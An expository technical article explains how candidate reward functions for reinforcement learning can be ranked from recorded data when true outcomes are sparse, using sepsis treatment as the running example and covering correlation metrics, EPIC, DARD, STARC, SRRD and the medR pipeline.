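# Ranking reward functions offline with proxy metrics when true outcomes are sparse

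## Reward functions, recorded data and outcomes that are seldom observed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the system receives after each step, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. Somebody has to write this rule or train a model to supply it, and most practical goals allow several plausible versions. A researcher working on hospital treatment might reward the system for every patient who survives, or for every hour in which a patient's organs work better than the hour before. Systems trained on these two rules may well treat the same patient differently.

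Choosing between such candidate rewards is fairly simple if one can train a system on each and see what it does. In intensive care nobody can do this, and on physical robots it is slow and expensive. The ground-truth outcome, which is the result people care about, may also appear in the available data late, rarely or unreliably. Researchers have therefore begun to score candidate rewards on existing data. Such a score is a proxy metric because it stands in for a direct test of the reward. It should not be confused with the reward, which the learning system maximises, or with the outcome.

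### Reinforcement learning from hospital records

Sepsis is a useful running example. It occurs when the body's uncontrolled response to an infection damages the organs. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* gives an estimate of 21.4 million deaths from sepsis worldwide in 2021. Two of the main treatments are intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians adjust the doses throughout a patient's stay, often without clear evidence about which choice is best.

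Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, turned this into a reinforcement learning problem using the records of 19,275 patients. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, though other groups use one-hour steps. The *state* describes the patient at one step, using 47 recorded features such as vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the treatment during that step. They sorted doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, from none to the highest quarter, which gives 25 possible combinations. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Clinicians' actual practice is also a policy, called the *behaviour policy* because it produced the data. A *trajectory* is one patient's stay written as a sequence of states and actions.

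The *return* is the total reward along a trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard formula:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here τ is the trajectory, H is its number of steps, s and a are the state and action at each step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight later results such as survival get relative to quick physiological improvement. The learning system searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

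Gottesman and colleagues use a reward that is zero until the end of the stay, then +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, the final reward is multiplied by 0.95¹³, or about 0.51, so a survivor's return is roughly 51. Mortality in their cohort was 21%, so the average return under the clinicians' policy is about 0.51 × (79 − 21), or 30. Because of discounting, a policy can raise its expected return by shortening successful stays or postponing deaths, as well as by saving lives. For example, if a patient survives after only six steps, the return is about 74.

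Other researchers also assign rewards before the final outcome. The sepsis reward in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses the patient's lactate level and SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, a measure of organ failure), and adds +15 for survival or −15 for death at the end. Both reward functions are meant to promote survival, but they differ in how much they reward improvement along the way. A ranking method has to resolve this kind of difference.

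In standard reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and observes what follows. *Offline* reinforcement learning, also known as batch reinforcement learning, uses only stored trajectories. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, identify the lack of exploration as the key difference, because the system cannot observe what would have followed an action that no clinician took. Gottesman and colleagues encountered this problem when their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, but there were no comparable untreated patients, so the algorithm rated the untried option above the one with a known bad record.

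### Four ways in which an outcome can be sparse

Researchers use the word "sparse" for several conditions that call for different remedies. A single dataset can suffer from all of them.

An outcome may come late. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, up to 20 treatment decisions precede the outcome. If the patient dies, it is unclear which decisions contributed, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. The outcome can also come after the stay ends. Gottesman and colleagues recorded deaths within 90 days of admission. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) worked with hourly records of 7,501 sepsis patients and preferred to base their outcome rewards on deaths before discharge from intensive care. They argued that a system should be judged only on what it controls, and that it might learn from a death 60 days after discharge that stabilising and discharging the patient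 had been a mistake. The choice of cut-off therefore changes which trajectories count as successes.

How rare an outcome is depends on the unit of counting. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) used a cohort of 18,472 sepsis patients, of whom 1,828 died, or about one in ten. Divided into hours, the same cohort yields about 2.6 million transitions between states, and only 0.07% of the states are deaths. A metric that treats each stay as one data point therefore has a reasonable number of deaths to work with, but deaths are very rare among the data points of a metric that looks at single hours.

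In robotics and language modelling, outcomes are more often missing because nobody has labelled them. A person has to watch the robot's attempt, or read the model's answer, and judge whether it succeeded. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a setting in which the learner receives feedback on only some of its episodes. Hospital data also have gaps. Rhee, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality*, reviewed the records of 568 patients who had died in six US hospitals or been discharged from them to hospice care, and could not establish a date of death for 49 of the 173 hospice patients. Paying for more annotation can often fill in missing labels, but it doesn't help when the outcome is a death that is rare or happens late.

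Finally, an outcome may be prompt and complete but still a noisy sign of how good the decisions were. As Xu and colleagues point out, a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. In a study by Rhee and colleagues, experienced clinicians examined 300 deaths of patients with sepsis. They found no identifiable fault in the care of 232 (77.3%) and rated only 36 deaths (12%) as even possibly preventable. The proportion of preventable deaths may be higher elsewhere, since *Patient characteristics in sepsis-related deaths* cites a commentary by Laura Evans noting that the six hospitals studied followed sepsis guidelines much better than most. Rhee and colleagues also sampled only deaths, so their study cannot show how many patients survive bad decisions. Even so, a score that counts every death as evidence of bad treatment will be wrong about a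 large share of them.

Such noise averages out over thousands of patients only if it is unrelated to treatment. In intensive care the two are related, because sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and also die more often. An analysis that does not adjust for severity can therefore make a helpful treatment look harmful.

### Training a policy and watching what it does

The usual way to test a reward function is to train a policy on it and examine how the policy behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) calls this the "rollout method", where a rollout is a trajectory produced by the trained policy. The method can reveal large differences between reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot that had to press a button. All eight passed the preliminary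 checks, but after a million training steps on each, the policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

The well-known automated version is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions at a time as code. The system trained a policy in simulation on each candidate whose code ran, scored the policies on the actual task with a fitness function, and returned the best candidate to GPT-4 for revision. Each search repeated this for five rounds, and each task had five searches, for up to 80 policy trainings per search and 400 per task. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Many later systems follow the same loop, and *MLREF* (2026) still uses 80 trainings as the budget to match.

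Eureka could do this because its simulator made policy learning up to a thousand times faster and because the fitness function was available throughout the search. Physical robots can't be trained that fast. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) compared reward models for a robot arm. They describe real-world training as both the most direct test and the most expensive. They ran it on three of their five tasks, with 20 trials for each condition. To compare the many other variants, they used 250 recorded attempts that people had graded by hand.

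In medicine, the objection to trying out candidate rewards is more about danger than cost. It would mean treating patients under the resulting policies, some of which would presumably be as bad as the button-pressing policy that never succeeded. Xu and colleagues rule this out on ethical grounds, and Riachi and colleagues describe testing a policy on patients as infeasible or even unethical.

Faults in the rollout method matter because people judge offline scores against it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that when a policy turns out badly, the method cannot distinguish a faulty reward from a training procedure that failed to optimise it. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, adds that success rates also depend on exploration, the policy's architecture and the environment's dynamics. Good behaviour can also mislead, because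 many reward functions will produce the desired behaviour in one environment but only a few of them match what the user prefers.

The remaining option is to compute a proxy metric from the stored trajectories. For example, Xu and colleagues correlate the return each candidate reward function assigns to past patients with those patients' outcomes. Off-policy evaluation also uses stored trajectories, but to estimate how well a given policy would perform rather than to assess the reward function.

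### Measuring agreement

Many proxy metrics compare the returns that a candidate reward function assigns to recorded trajectories with some record of how those trajectories turned out. Suppose clinicians have graded five hospital stays from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Patient | Clinicians' grade | Outcome | Return under the candidate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | died | 2 |
| B | 2 | died | 6 |
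| C | 3 | survived | 4 |
| D | 4 | survived | 8 |
| E | 5 | survived | 10 |

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line. For each patient, we multiply the grade's difference from the average grade by the return's difference from the average return, then add up the products. Dividing this sum by a term for the spread of both lists keeps the result between −1 and 1. Here it is 18/√(10 × 40), or 0.9.

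*Rank correlation* uses only the order. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of patients that the grade and the return put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine of the ten pairs agree and one (B and C) disagrees, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Spearman's rho, which is the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks, is 0.9. On both scales, 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order.

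*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires only that each outcome be labelled a success or a failure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher return than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The table contains six such pairs, and the survivor has the higher return in five of them. The exception is again C against B. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with an expected 0.5 for random ranking.

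These measures can disagree. If the reward gave patient E a return of 100 instead of 10, the Pearson correlation would fall to about 0.74, but the other measures would stay the same because the order would not change. A few extreme returns can therefore distort Pearson correlation. The order-based measures have the opposite weakness, because they ignore the size of the gap between two patients. If the only recorded outcomes are "died" and "survived", four of the ten pairs in the table are tied and cannot count for or against the reward. Some versions of rank correlation correct for this by counting tied pairs separately, as *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) does.

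Thiruvenkadam and colleagues score each reward model by applying Kendall's tau and AUROC to recorded robot attempts. The same statistics can then be used to check whether these scores put the reward models in the same order as the success rates of policies trained on them. A reward model may order past trajectories almost perfectly and still train a poor policy, so high scores on recorded attempts do not guarantee that the scores will match the order of policy success rates.

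Several research groups call this kind of screening reward "verification", a term that can imply a stronger guarantee than the screening gives. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses it for checks for coding errors and for tests such as whether a candidate ranks successful trajectories above failed ones. These checks help researchers rank candidates or reject some of them before costly training. Formal verification is a different procedure. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, used a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities, to analyse a sepsis policy within a mathematical model built from about 17,000 patient records. Those results are exact for the model, though not necessarily for patients. Passing an offline screen gives no comparable guarantee, even within a model, because it shows only that a reward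 scored better than its rivals on one set of recorded data.

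## What it means for one reward function to be better than another

Scoring reward functions requires a standard for what makes one better than another, and researchers have used at least three. Under the *ordering* standard, a good candidate ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true outcome does. The *best-policy* standard requires only that the same policy ranks first under both. Under the *learner* standard, a good candidate leads a particular learning system with limited data to a policy that does well on the true outcome.

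### How the three standards can disagree

Suppose a hospital must choose one of three treatments, with survival rates of 80% for A, 75% for B and 40% for C. A simple learner compares one patient's record per treatment and adopts the treatment that earned the most reward, breaking ties at random. The table shows the true objective alongside two candidate rewards that give each treatment a fixed number.

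| Reward | A | B | C | Correct order? | Correct best treatment? | Expected survival under the learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival itself | 1 if alive, else 0 | same | same | yes | yes | 71% |
| Candidate 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | no | yes | 80% |
| Candidate 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | no | no | 75% |

The survival reward is the true objective, yet it gives this learner the worst result. Individual patients' outcomes are so noisy that the learner picks C 18% of the time. Candidate 2 favours the wrong treatment, but that treatment is nearly as good as the best one, and the learner always finds it. With many more records, the survival reward would lead the learner to A and give a better result than Candidate 2.

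A candidate's *regret* is the true value lost by following the policy it ranks highest. Candidate 1's regret is zero and Candidate 2's is 5 percentage points. But if treatment A ran out, Candidate 1 would rank C above B, and its regret would rise to 35 points. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives a similar example.

The ordering standard requires more than ranking the treatments correctly, because a policy can also mix them. A candidate that gives A, B and C the values 3, 2 and 1 ranks the three treatments correctly, but it rates a coin toss between A and C as highly as B, although the coin toss saves 60% of patients and B saves 75%. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier proof that two reward functions which never rank a pair of policies in opposite ways must order all policies identically, unless one of them rates all policies equally. Practically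 every candidate will therefore get some pair of policies backwards, so ranking candidates by this standard requires knowing how much harm the mistakes do.

Researchers have not settled on one standard. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders its measures from weak, which require a match only on the best action, to strong, which require a match on the whole structure of the reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures agreement on the ranking of trajectories, and aims for aligned reward functions "rather than reward functions that can train policies".

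### Reward and fitness

The learner standard owes much to research on where animals' rewards come from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated *fitness*, by which evolution or a designer judges an agent's whole history, from *reward*, the signal from which the agent learns. For a given agent A, they defined the optimal reward function as

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}[F(h)]$$

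Here h is the history that results when the agent learns from reward r in an environment drawn at random from some set, and F is the fitness of that history. Under this definition, r does not have to resemble F.

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues placed an agent in a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry and nothing for drinking. It could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many produced more fitness than the best reward based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The best gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry. The size of this gap mattered because some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive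 that the agent did not eat often enough.

The agent used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action. Given unlimited experience, it would find the best policy for whatever reward it received, but it had only one lifetime to learn. Under a fitness-based reward, drinking leads to a reward only after the agent has walked to the food and eaten. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves the reward immediately. In another experiment, food was hidden in boxes and appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded the agent for opening boxes, so it had already learned to open them when the food appeared.

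The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) connects this line of work with bounded rationality. An agent that cannot plan far ahead or observe its whole environment may do worse at a task by optimising the task's own reward than another one. The best reward therefore depends on the agent that is learning, which a comparison of the reward functions alone cannot take into account. Singh and colleagues found the best rewards by simulating entire agent lifetimes under thousands of candidates, which is impossible with patients. The distances described below deal with the ordering and best-policy standards, which are less demanding.

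### Changes that should not alter the score

Some changes to a reward function don't affect how it ranks policies, and an agreement score should ignore them. The simplest is positive rescaling. For example, doubling every reward doubles every policy's expected return, so the ranking stays the same.

*Potential-based shaping* is less obvious. The designer picks any function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

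$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let Φ be minus the patient's SOFA score and the discount factor γ be 0.9. When the score falls from 10 to 8, the extra reward is 0.9 × (−8) + 10, or 2.8. If it then rises back to 10, the extra reward is 0.9 × (−10) + 8, or −1. With the second step discounted, the total is 2.8 − 0.9 = 1.9. A patient whose score stays at 10 for both steps earns 1 + 0.9, which is also 1.9. A policy therefore gains nothing by letting a patient deteriorate and then recover.

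Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy because the intermediate terms cancel. Over T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where Φ is the potential and s₀ and s_T are the first and last states. If the process never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect. If the process ends, the potential must be zero in every final state for the argument to hold. Hospital stays end, so this condition matters for rewards like those Xu and colleagues compare.

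Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form preserves the best policies whatever the environment's dynamics (the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another). They also proved that any other added reward changes the best policy under some combination of original reward and dynamics. They traced some well-known failures to such additions, including a simulated cyclist that received a reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles.

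The theorem covers all possible environments. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends it to cases where the designer knows certain things about the dynamics. In one fully specified environment, more changes are harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the best policies. For instance, if a drug cures half of the patients who take it, a reward of 10 for a cure and 0 otherwise has the same expected value as a reward of 5 in either case. Replacing one with the other is an example of *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible next states (S′) without changing the average. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that, in a given environment, two reward functions order all policies identically if and only if they differ by positive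 rescaling, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution.

Shaping affects how an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner with unshaped rewards whose initial value estimates are adjusted by the potential. A good potential therefore gives the learner a head start. Two candidates that differ only by shaping are equal under the ordering and best-policy standards, but a learner with limited data may do much better with one of them. A score that ignores shaping cannot reflect this advantage.

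### EPIC

The size of the difference between two reward functions does not show how differently they order policies. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward and a large multiple of it are far apart but order policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but order policies in opposite ways. The usual remedy is to *canonicalise* both rewards, which means replacing each with a standard version with the shaping removed, then *normalise* them to remove differences of scale, and finally *measure* the distance between the results.

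*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced the first such method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its canonical version of a reward R is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S and S′ are states drawn independently from one distribution and A is a randomly drawn action. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′ and subtracts the average reward for leaving s. Raising the potential of s lowers both the original reward and the average that the formula subtracts, so the effects cancel. The final term removes any constant. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ of the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions, which takes care of scale, and converts it into a distance between 0 and 1:

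$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A world with two states, sick and well, can illustrate this. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and all four transitions have equal weight. Reward P is 1 whenever the patient is well at the end of a step. Reward Q is P plus potential-based shaping, with a potential of 2 when well and 0 when sick. Reward R is 1 only when a sick patient becomes well.

| Transition | P | Q | R | Canonical P | Canonical Q | Canonical R |
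|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sick → sick | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| sick → well | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| well → sick | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| well → well | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

For a recovery under Q, the original reward is 2, the average reward for leaving "well" is −1, the average for leaving "sick" is 1, and the overall average is 0. The canonical value is 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The canonical versions of P and Q are identical, so their distance is 0. Those of P and R have a correlation of about 0.45 and a distance of about 0.53. The difference is real, since R would reward a policy for making healthy patients relapse in order to cure them again. Without canonicalisation, the correlation with P would be 0.71 for Q and 0.58 for R, making Q's harmless change look nearly as serious as R's harmful one.

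EPIC also comes with a bound on regret. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for rewards R_A and R_B, and G_A is expected return under R_A, then

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

Here ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the reward's values, and K reflects how well the transitions used in the comparison cover those the two policies would produce. The bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it is a very loose estimate of regret. With γ at 0.95, a distance of 0.1 and K equal to 1, it allows a regret of 32 times ‖R_A‖₂.

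The experiments are more encouraging. In a simulated maze, one reward model learned from labelled rewards and another learned from preferences had distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward. Policies trained on them had returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two models inferred from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies had returns of −27 and −31. The same distances predicted returns in a second maze where the wall was in a different place.

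A reward called Mirage, built to defeat the method, matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 on transitions from an expert policy, but a policy trained on it scored −30. The distance rose to 0.4 only when the transitions came from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Hospital records are more like the expert's transitions than the mixture, since clinicians do not explore at random.

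The same study tried a simpler baseline, the correlation between the two rewards' returns over whole trajectories. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from each return, so this baseline is unreliable when trajectories start in different states. In one simple task, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. Patients also arrive in very different conditions, so any score based on returns has the same weakness.

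### Using the environment's dynamics

EPIC draws the states S and S′ independently, so its averages include transitions that could never happen, such as a patient going from septic shock to full health within an hour. A learned reward function has never seen such cases, and its values there are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the dynamics to stay close to feasible transitions:

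$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ one that can follow s′. In simulated physical tasks with learned rewards, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than earlier methods. This was still true in most cases when a learned model of the dynamics replaced the true one. DARD works badly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison.

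DARD only partly achieves its aim. Its last term pairs S′ with S″, and although both lie near the transition being evaluated, the transition from S′ to S″ may be impossible. Skalse and colleagues constructed a three-state cycle in which two rewards are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. DARD assigns them a positive distance, even though every policy has zero return under both. DARD also has no proven bound on regret.

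Their own proposal, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), is a family of distances for a known environment. The canonicalisation step has to remove both shaping and S′-redistribution. One way to do this is to choose any fixed policy π, work out its value V^π(s), the expected return from each state under R, and compute

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

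where S′ follows the environment's dynamics. Dividing by a measure of size and taking a distance completes the procedure. The result is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies identically, so STARC is a graded version of the ordering standard.

STARC bounds regret in both directions. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that R₂ rates at least as highly, and let the worst-case regret be the most that this can cost under R₁. Then

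$$L \cdot \text{range}_1 \cdot d(R_1,R_2) \;\le\; \text{worst-case regret} \;\le\; U \cdot \text{range}_1 \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

where range₁ is the gap between the best and worst expected returns under R₁, and L and U are positive constants. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues also proved that any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

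By this definition, EPIC does not bound worst-case regret. Its theorem bounds regret only relative to ‖R_A‖₂, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same. If a reward has huge values on impossible transitions and small ones elsewhere, even the worst policy can satisfy EPIC's bound. Skalse and colleagues reasonably argue that a loss matters in proportion to what one could have gained. The EPIC distance can also be positive between rewards that order policies identically in every environment.

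EPIC and STARC answer somewhat different questions. The EPIC paper, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, had already acknowledged that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and argued that no distance could give one across arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and regret is always zero. STARC can give a lower bound because it assumes a fixed environment. EPIC needs no knowledge of the dynamics, and its distances still apply if the dynamics change. In one gridworld, two reward functions have the same optimal path beside a cliff if the agent never slips, but different optimal paths if it might. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27 in both cases.

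Skalse and colleagues compared the methods on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance of the same form. A different choice of norms had a much larger effect, reducing the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation to 0.052. On a simulated robot arm, the STARC estimate put four altered rewards in the expected order, but it gave a distance of about 0.9 to a shaped version of the true reward, when the distance should have been 0. In an environment of that size, the estimated distances may be good enough for ranking even if their values are inaccurate.

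### Comparing rewards on a small share of transitions

Recorded data usually cover only a fraction of the possible transitions. A 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time will see fewer than 400 of them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that these gaps distort the sample-based version of EPIC, because it divides sums of rewards by the expected number of transitions, even when some are missing. In an eight-state example, the canonical value of one transition should have stayed the same under any shaping. Its standard deviation over 1,000 random shaping potentials was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

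One objection to STARC is that it needs the value of a policy, and estimating that can take about as much computation as the training that such methods are meant to avoid. With hospital data, the policy could be the clinicians' own, but the records would still not show what untried treatments lead to.

Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), builds its averages from the transitions present in the sample:

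$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') &+ \gamma\,[M(s',S_1) - M(S_3,S_4)] - M(s,S_2) \\ &+ \gamma^2\,[M(S_1,S_5) - M(S_4,S_5)] + \gamma\,[M(S_3,S_6) - M(S_2,S_6)] \end{aligned}$$

Here M(X,Y) is the average reward for moving from a state in X to a state in Y. S₁ and S₂ contain the states that follow s′ and s, respectively. S₃ contains the starting states of all sampled transitions, and S₄ contains the states that follow those. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow those in S₁ and S₂, respectively. The terms on the first line serve the same purpose as EPIC's, but some shaping remains because the states now come from different distributions, and the terms on the second line cancel it.

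Nyanhongo and colleagues proved an upper limit on the relative error that missing transitions cause in SRRD when two rewards differ only by shaping. This limit is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's if the sample contains nearly all the transitions that follow the environment's dynamics. In simulations on 20×20 grids, SRRD identified equivalent rewards at much lower coverage than EPIC or DARD did.

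Another test of SRRD used MIMIC-IV, a large set of hospital records, but it had little to do with choosing a good reward. A classifier had to identify which agent had produced a set of trajectories by comparing reward functions computed from them. With hand-specified rewards, it was right 59.2% of the time using SRRD, 57.3% using DARD, 56.5% using EPIC and 53.5% using uncanonicalised rewards. Across all seven domains and four kinds of reward, SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons.

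### The missing reference

All of these methods measure the distance between two reward functions, so they can rank candidates only if one of the two is the true reward or is known to be close to it. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for offline evaluation when the dataset contains ground-truth rewards. The maze experiments met this condition because the researchers had written the true reward themselves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* acknowledges that this is rarely possible outside benchmarks.

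It suggests two ways around the problem. One is to query the true reward a limited number of times, fit a stand-in, and compare the candidates with that. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, each candidate's measured distance is off by at most the distance between the stand-in and the true reward, but one still has to show that this distance is small. The other is to cluster the candidates and trust the largest cluster, because several methods arrived at similar answers. Their agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a mistake, as they might if every candidate relied on the same organ-failure score.

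Survival at the end of a hospital stay is hard to use as a reference because it is one outcome for a long series of decisions, while these distances compare rewards one transition at a time. If the whole outcome is assigned to the last step, the reference is zero for almost every transition. In Nanayakkara's cohort, only 0.07% of the hourly states were deaths, so a comparison with such a reference would rest on very few transitions. In robotics and language modelling, too, people usually judge a whole attempt or a whole answer, so the individual steps have no reference value.

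## Scoring a reward function by its correlation with recorded outcomes

Survival is too sparse to judge the rewards for single steps, but researchers can use it to judge the total reward over a whole hospital stay. They add up the rewards that a candidate function assigns to each past patient and check whether the patients with the highest returns did best. This method needs neither a reference reward function nor a trained policy, but researchers must decide what counts as doing well, and that decision can change how the candidates rank.

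### Early checks against mortality

In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) presented the comparison as a graph. Their reward was +15 for survival, −15 for death and zero before the end of the stay. They estimated the expected return of the clinicians' treatment in the records of 3,580 test patients, grouped the estimates into bins and calculated the death rate in each bin. Death rates fell as expected returns rose, except among the lowest returns, where data were scarce. They also used the graph to convert returns into death rates, which gave 13.9% for the clinicians' treatment, close to the actual 13.7%.

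This was a useful test of the estimates, but not of the reward. The reward depended only on whether the patient survived, so any reasonable estimate of its return had to be higher for the patients who lived.

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that gave feedback before the end of the stay. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of death f(o) from a patient's current observations o, and rewarded each fall in the log-odds of death:

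$$r(o,a,o') = \log\frac{f(o)}{1-f(o)} - \log\frac{f(o')}{1-f(o')}$$

Without discounting, the intermediate terms in the sum of rewards cancel, so the return depends only on the predicted risk at the start and at the end. A patient whose predicted risk falls from 50% to 10% has a return of about 2.2. This return will correlate with survival if the network predicts death well (it was right 73.1% of the time on test data). But the correlation would mainly be evidence that the prediction works, and would not establish whether the reward encourages good treatment.

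### How medR writes candidate rewards

Xu and colleagues use this kind of check to select a reward function. Their pipeline, medR, has a language model write 20 candidates as code, then selects one using three correlations.

The language model first chooses the measurements the reward will depend on. For each candidate, it receives summary statistics, the share of missing values, and the correlations with death and with treatment. The researchers instruct it to leave out measurements that closely follow the treatment, because including them could let a policy raise its reward simply by treating. They repeat the request, keep the measurements the model selects in at least 60% of runs, and ask clinicians to check the list. For sepsis, the resulting measurements were the SOFA score, base excess (a measure of the blood's acid balance), lactate, urine output, mean blood pressure and heart rate.

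Every candidate must have the same general form:

$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1) - \Phi(s_t,t) - \lambda\, C(a_t)$$

$$\Phi(s_t,t) = \delta(t)\sum_{f} \omega_f \, S_f(v_{t,f})\, U_f(\Delta t_{t,f})$$

Φ is a potential that describes the patient's health. For each measurement f, S scores how close the latest value v is to a healthy one, U reduces that score's influence as the hours Δt since the last reading increase, and ω is the measurement's weight. The factor δ shrinks the potential as the stay goes on, to discourage unnecessarily long stays. C is the cost of the treatment, and λ is its weight. The language model fills in details such as the healthy range for each measurement.

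The first two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, but they are not added to another reward. Because the intermediate potentials cancel, a policy can increase its return from these two terms only by improving the final state or reaching it sooner. Setting the final potential to zero, as in ordinary shaping, would remove this incentive.

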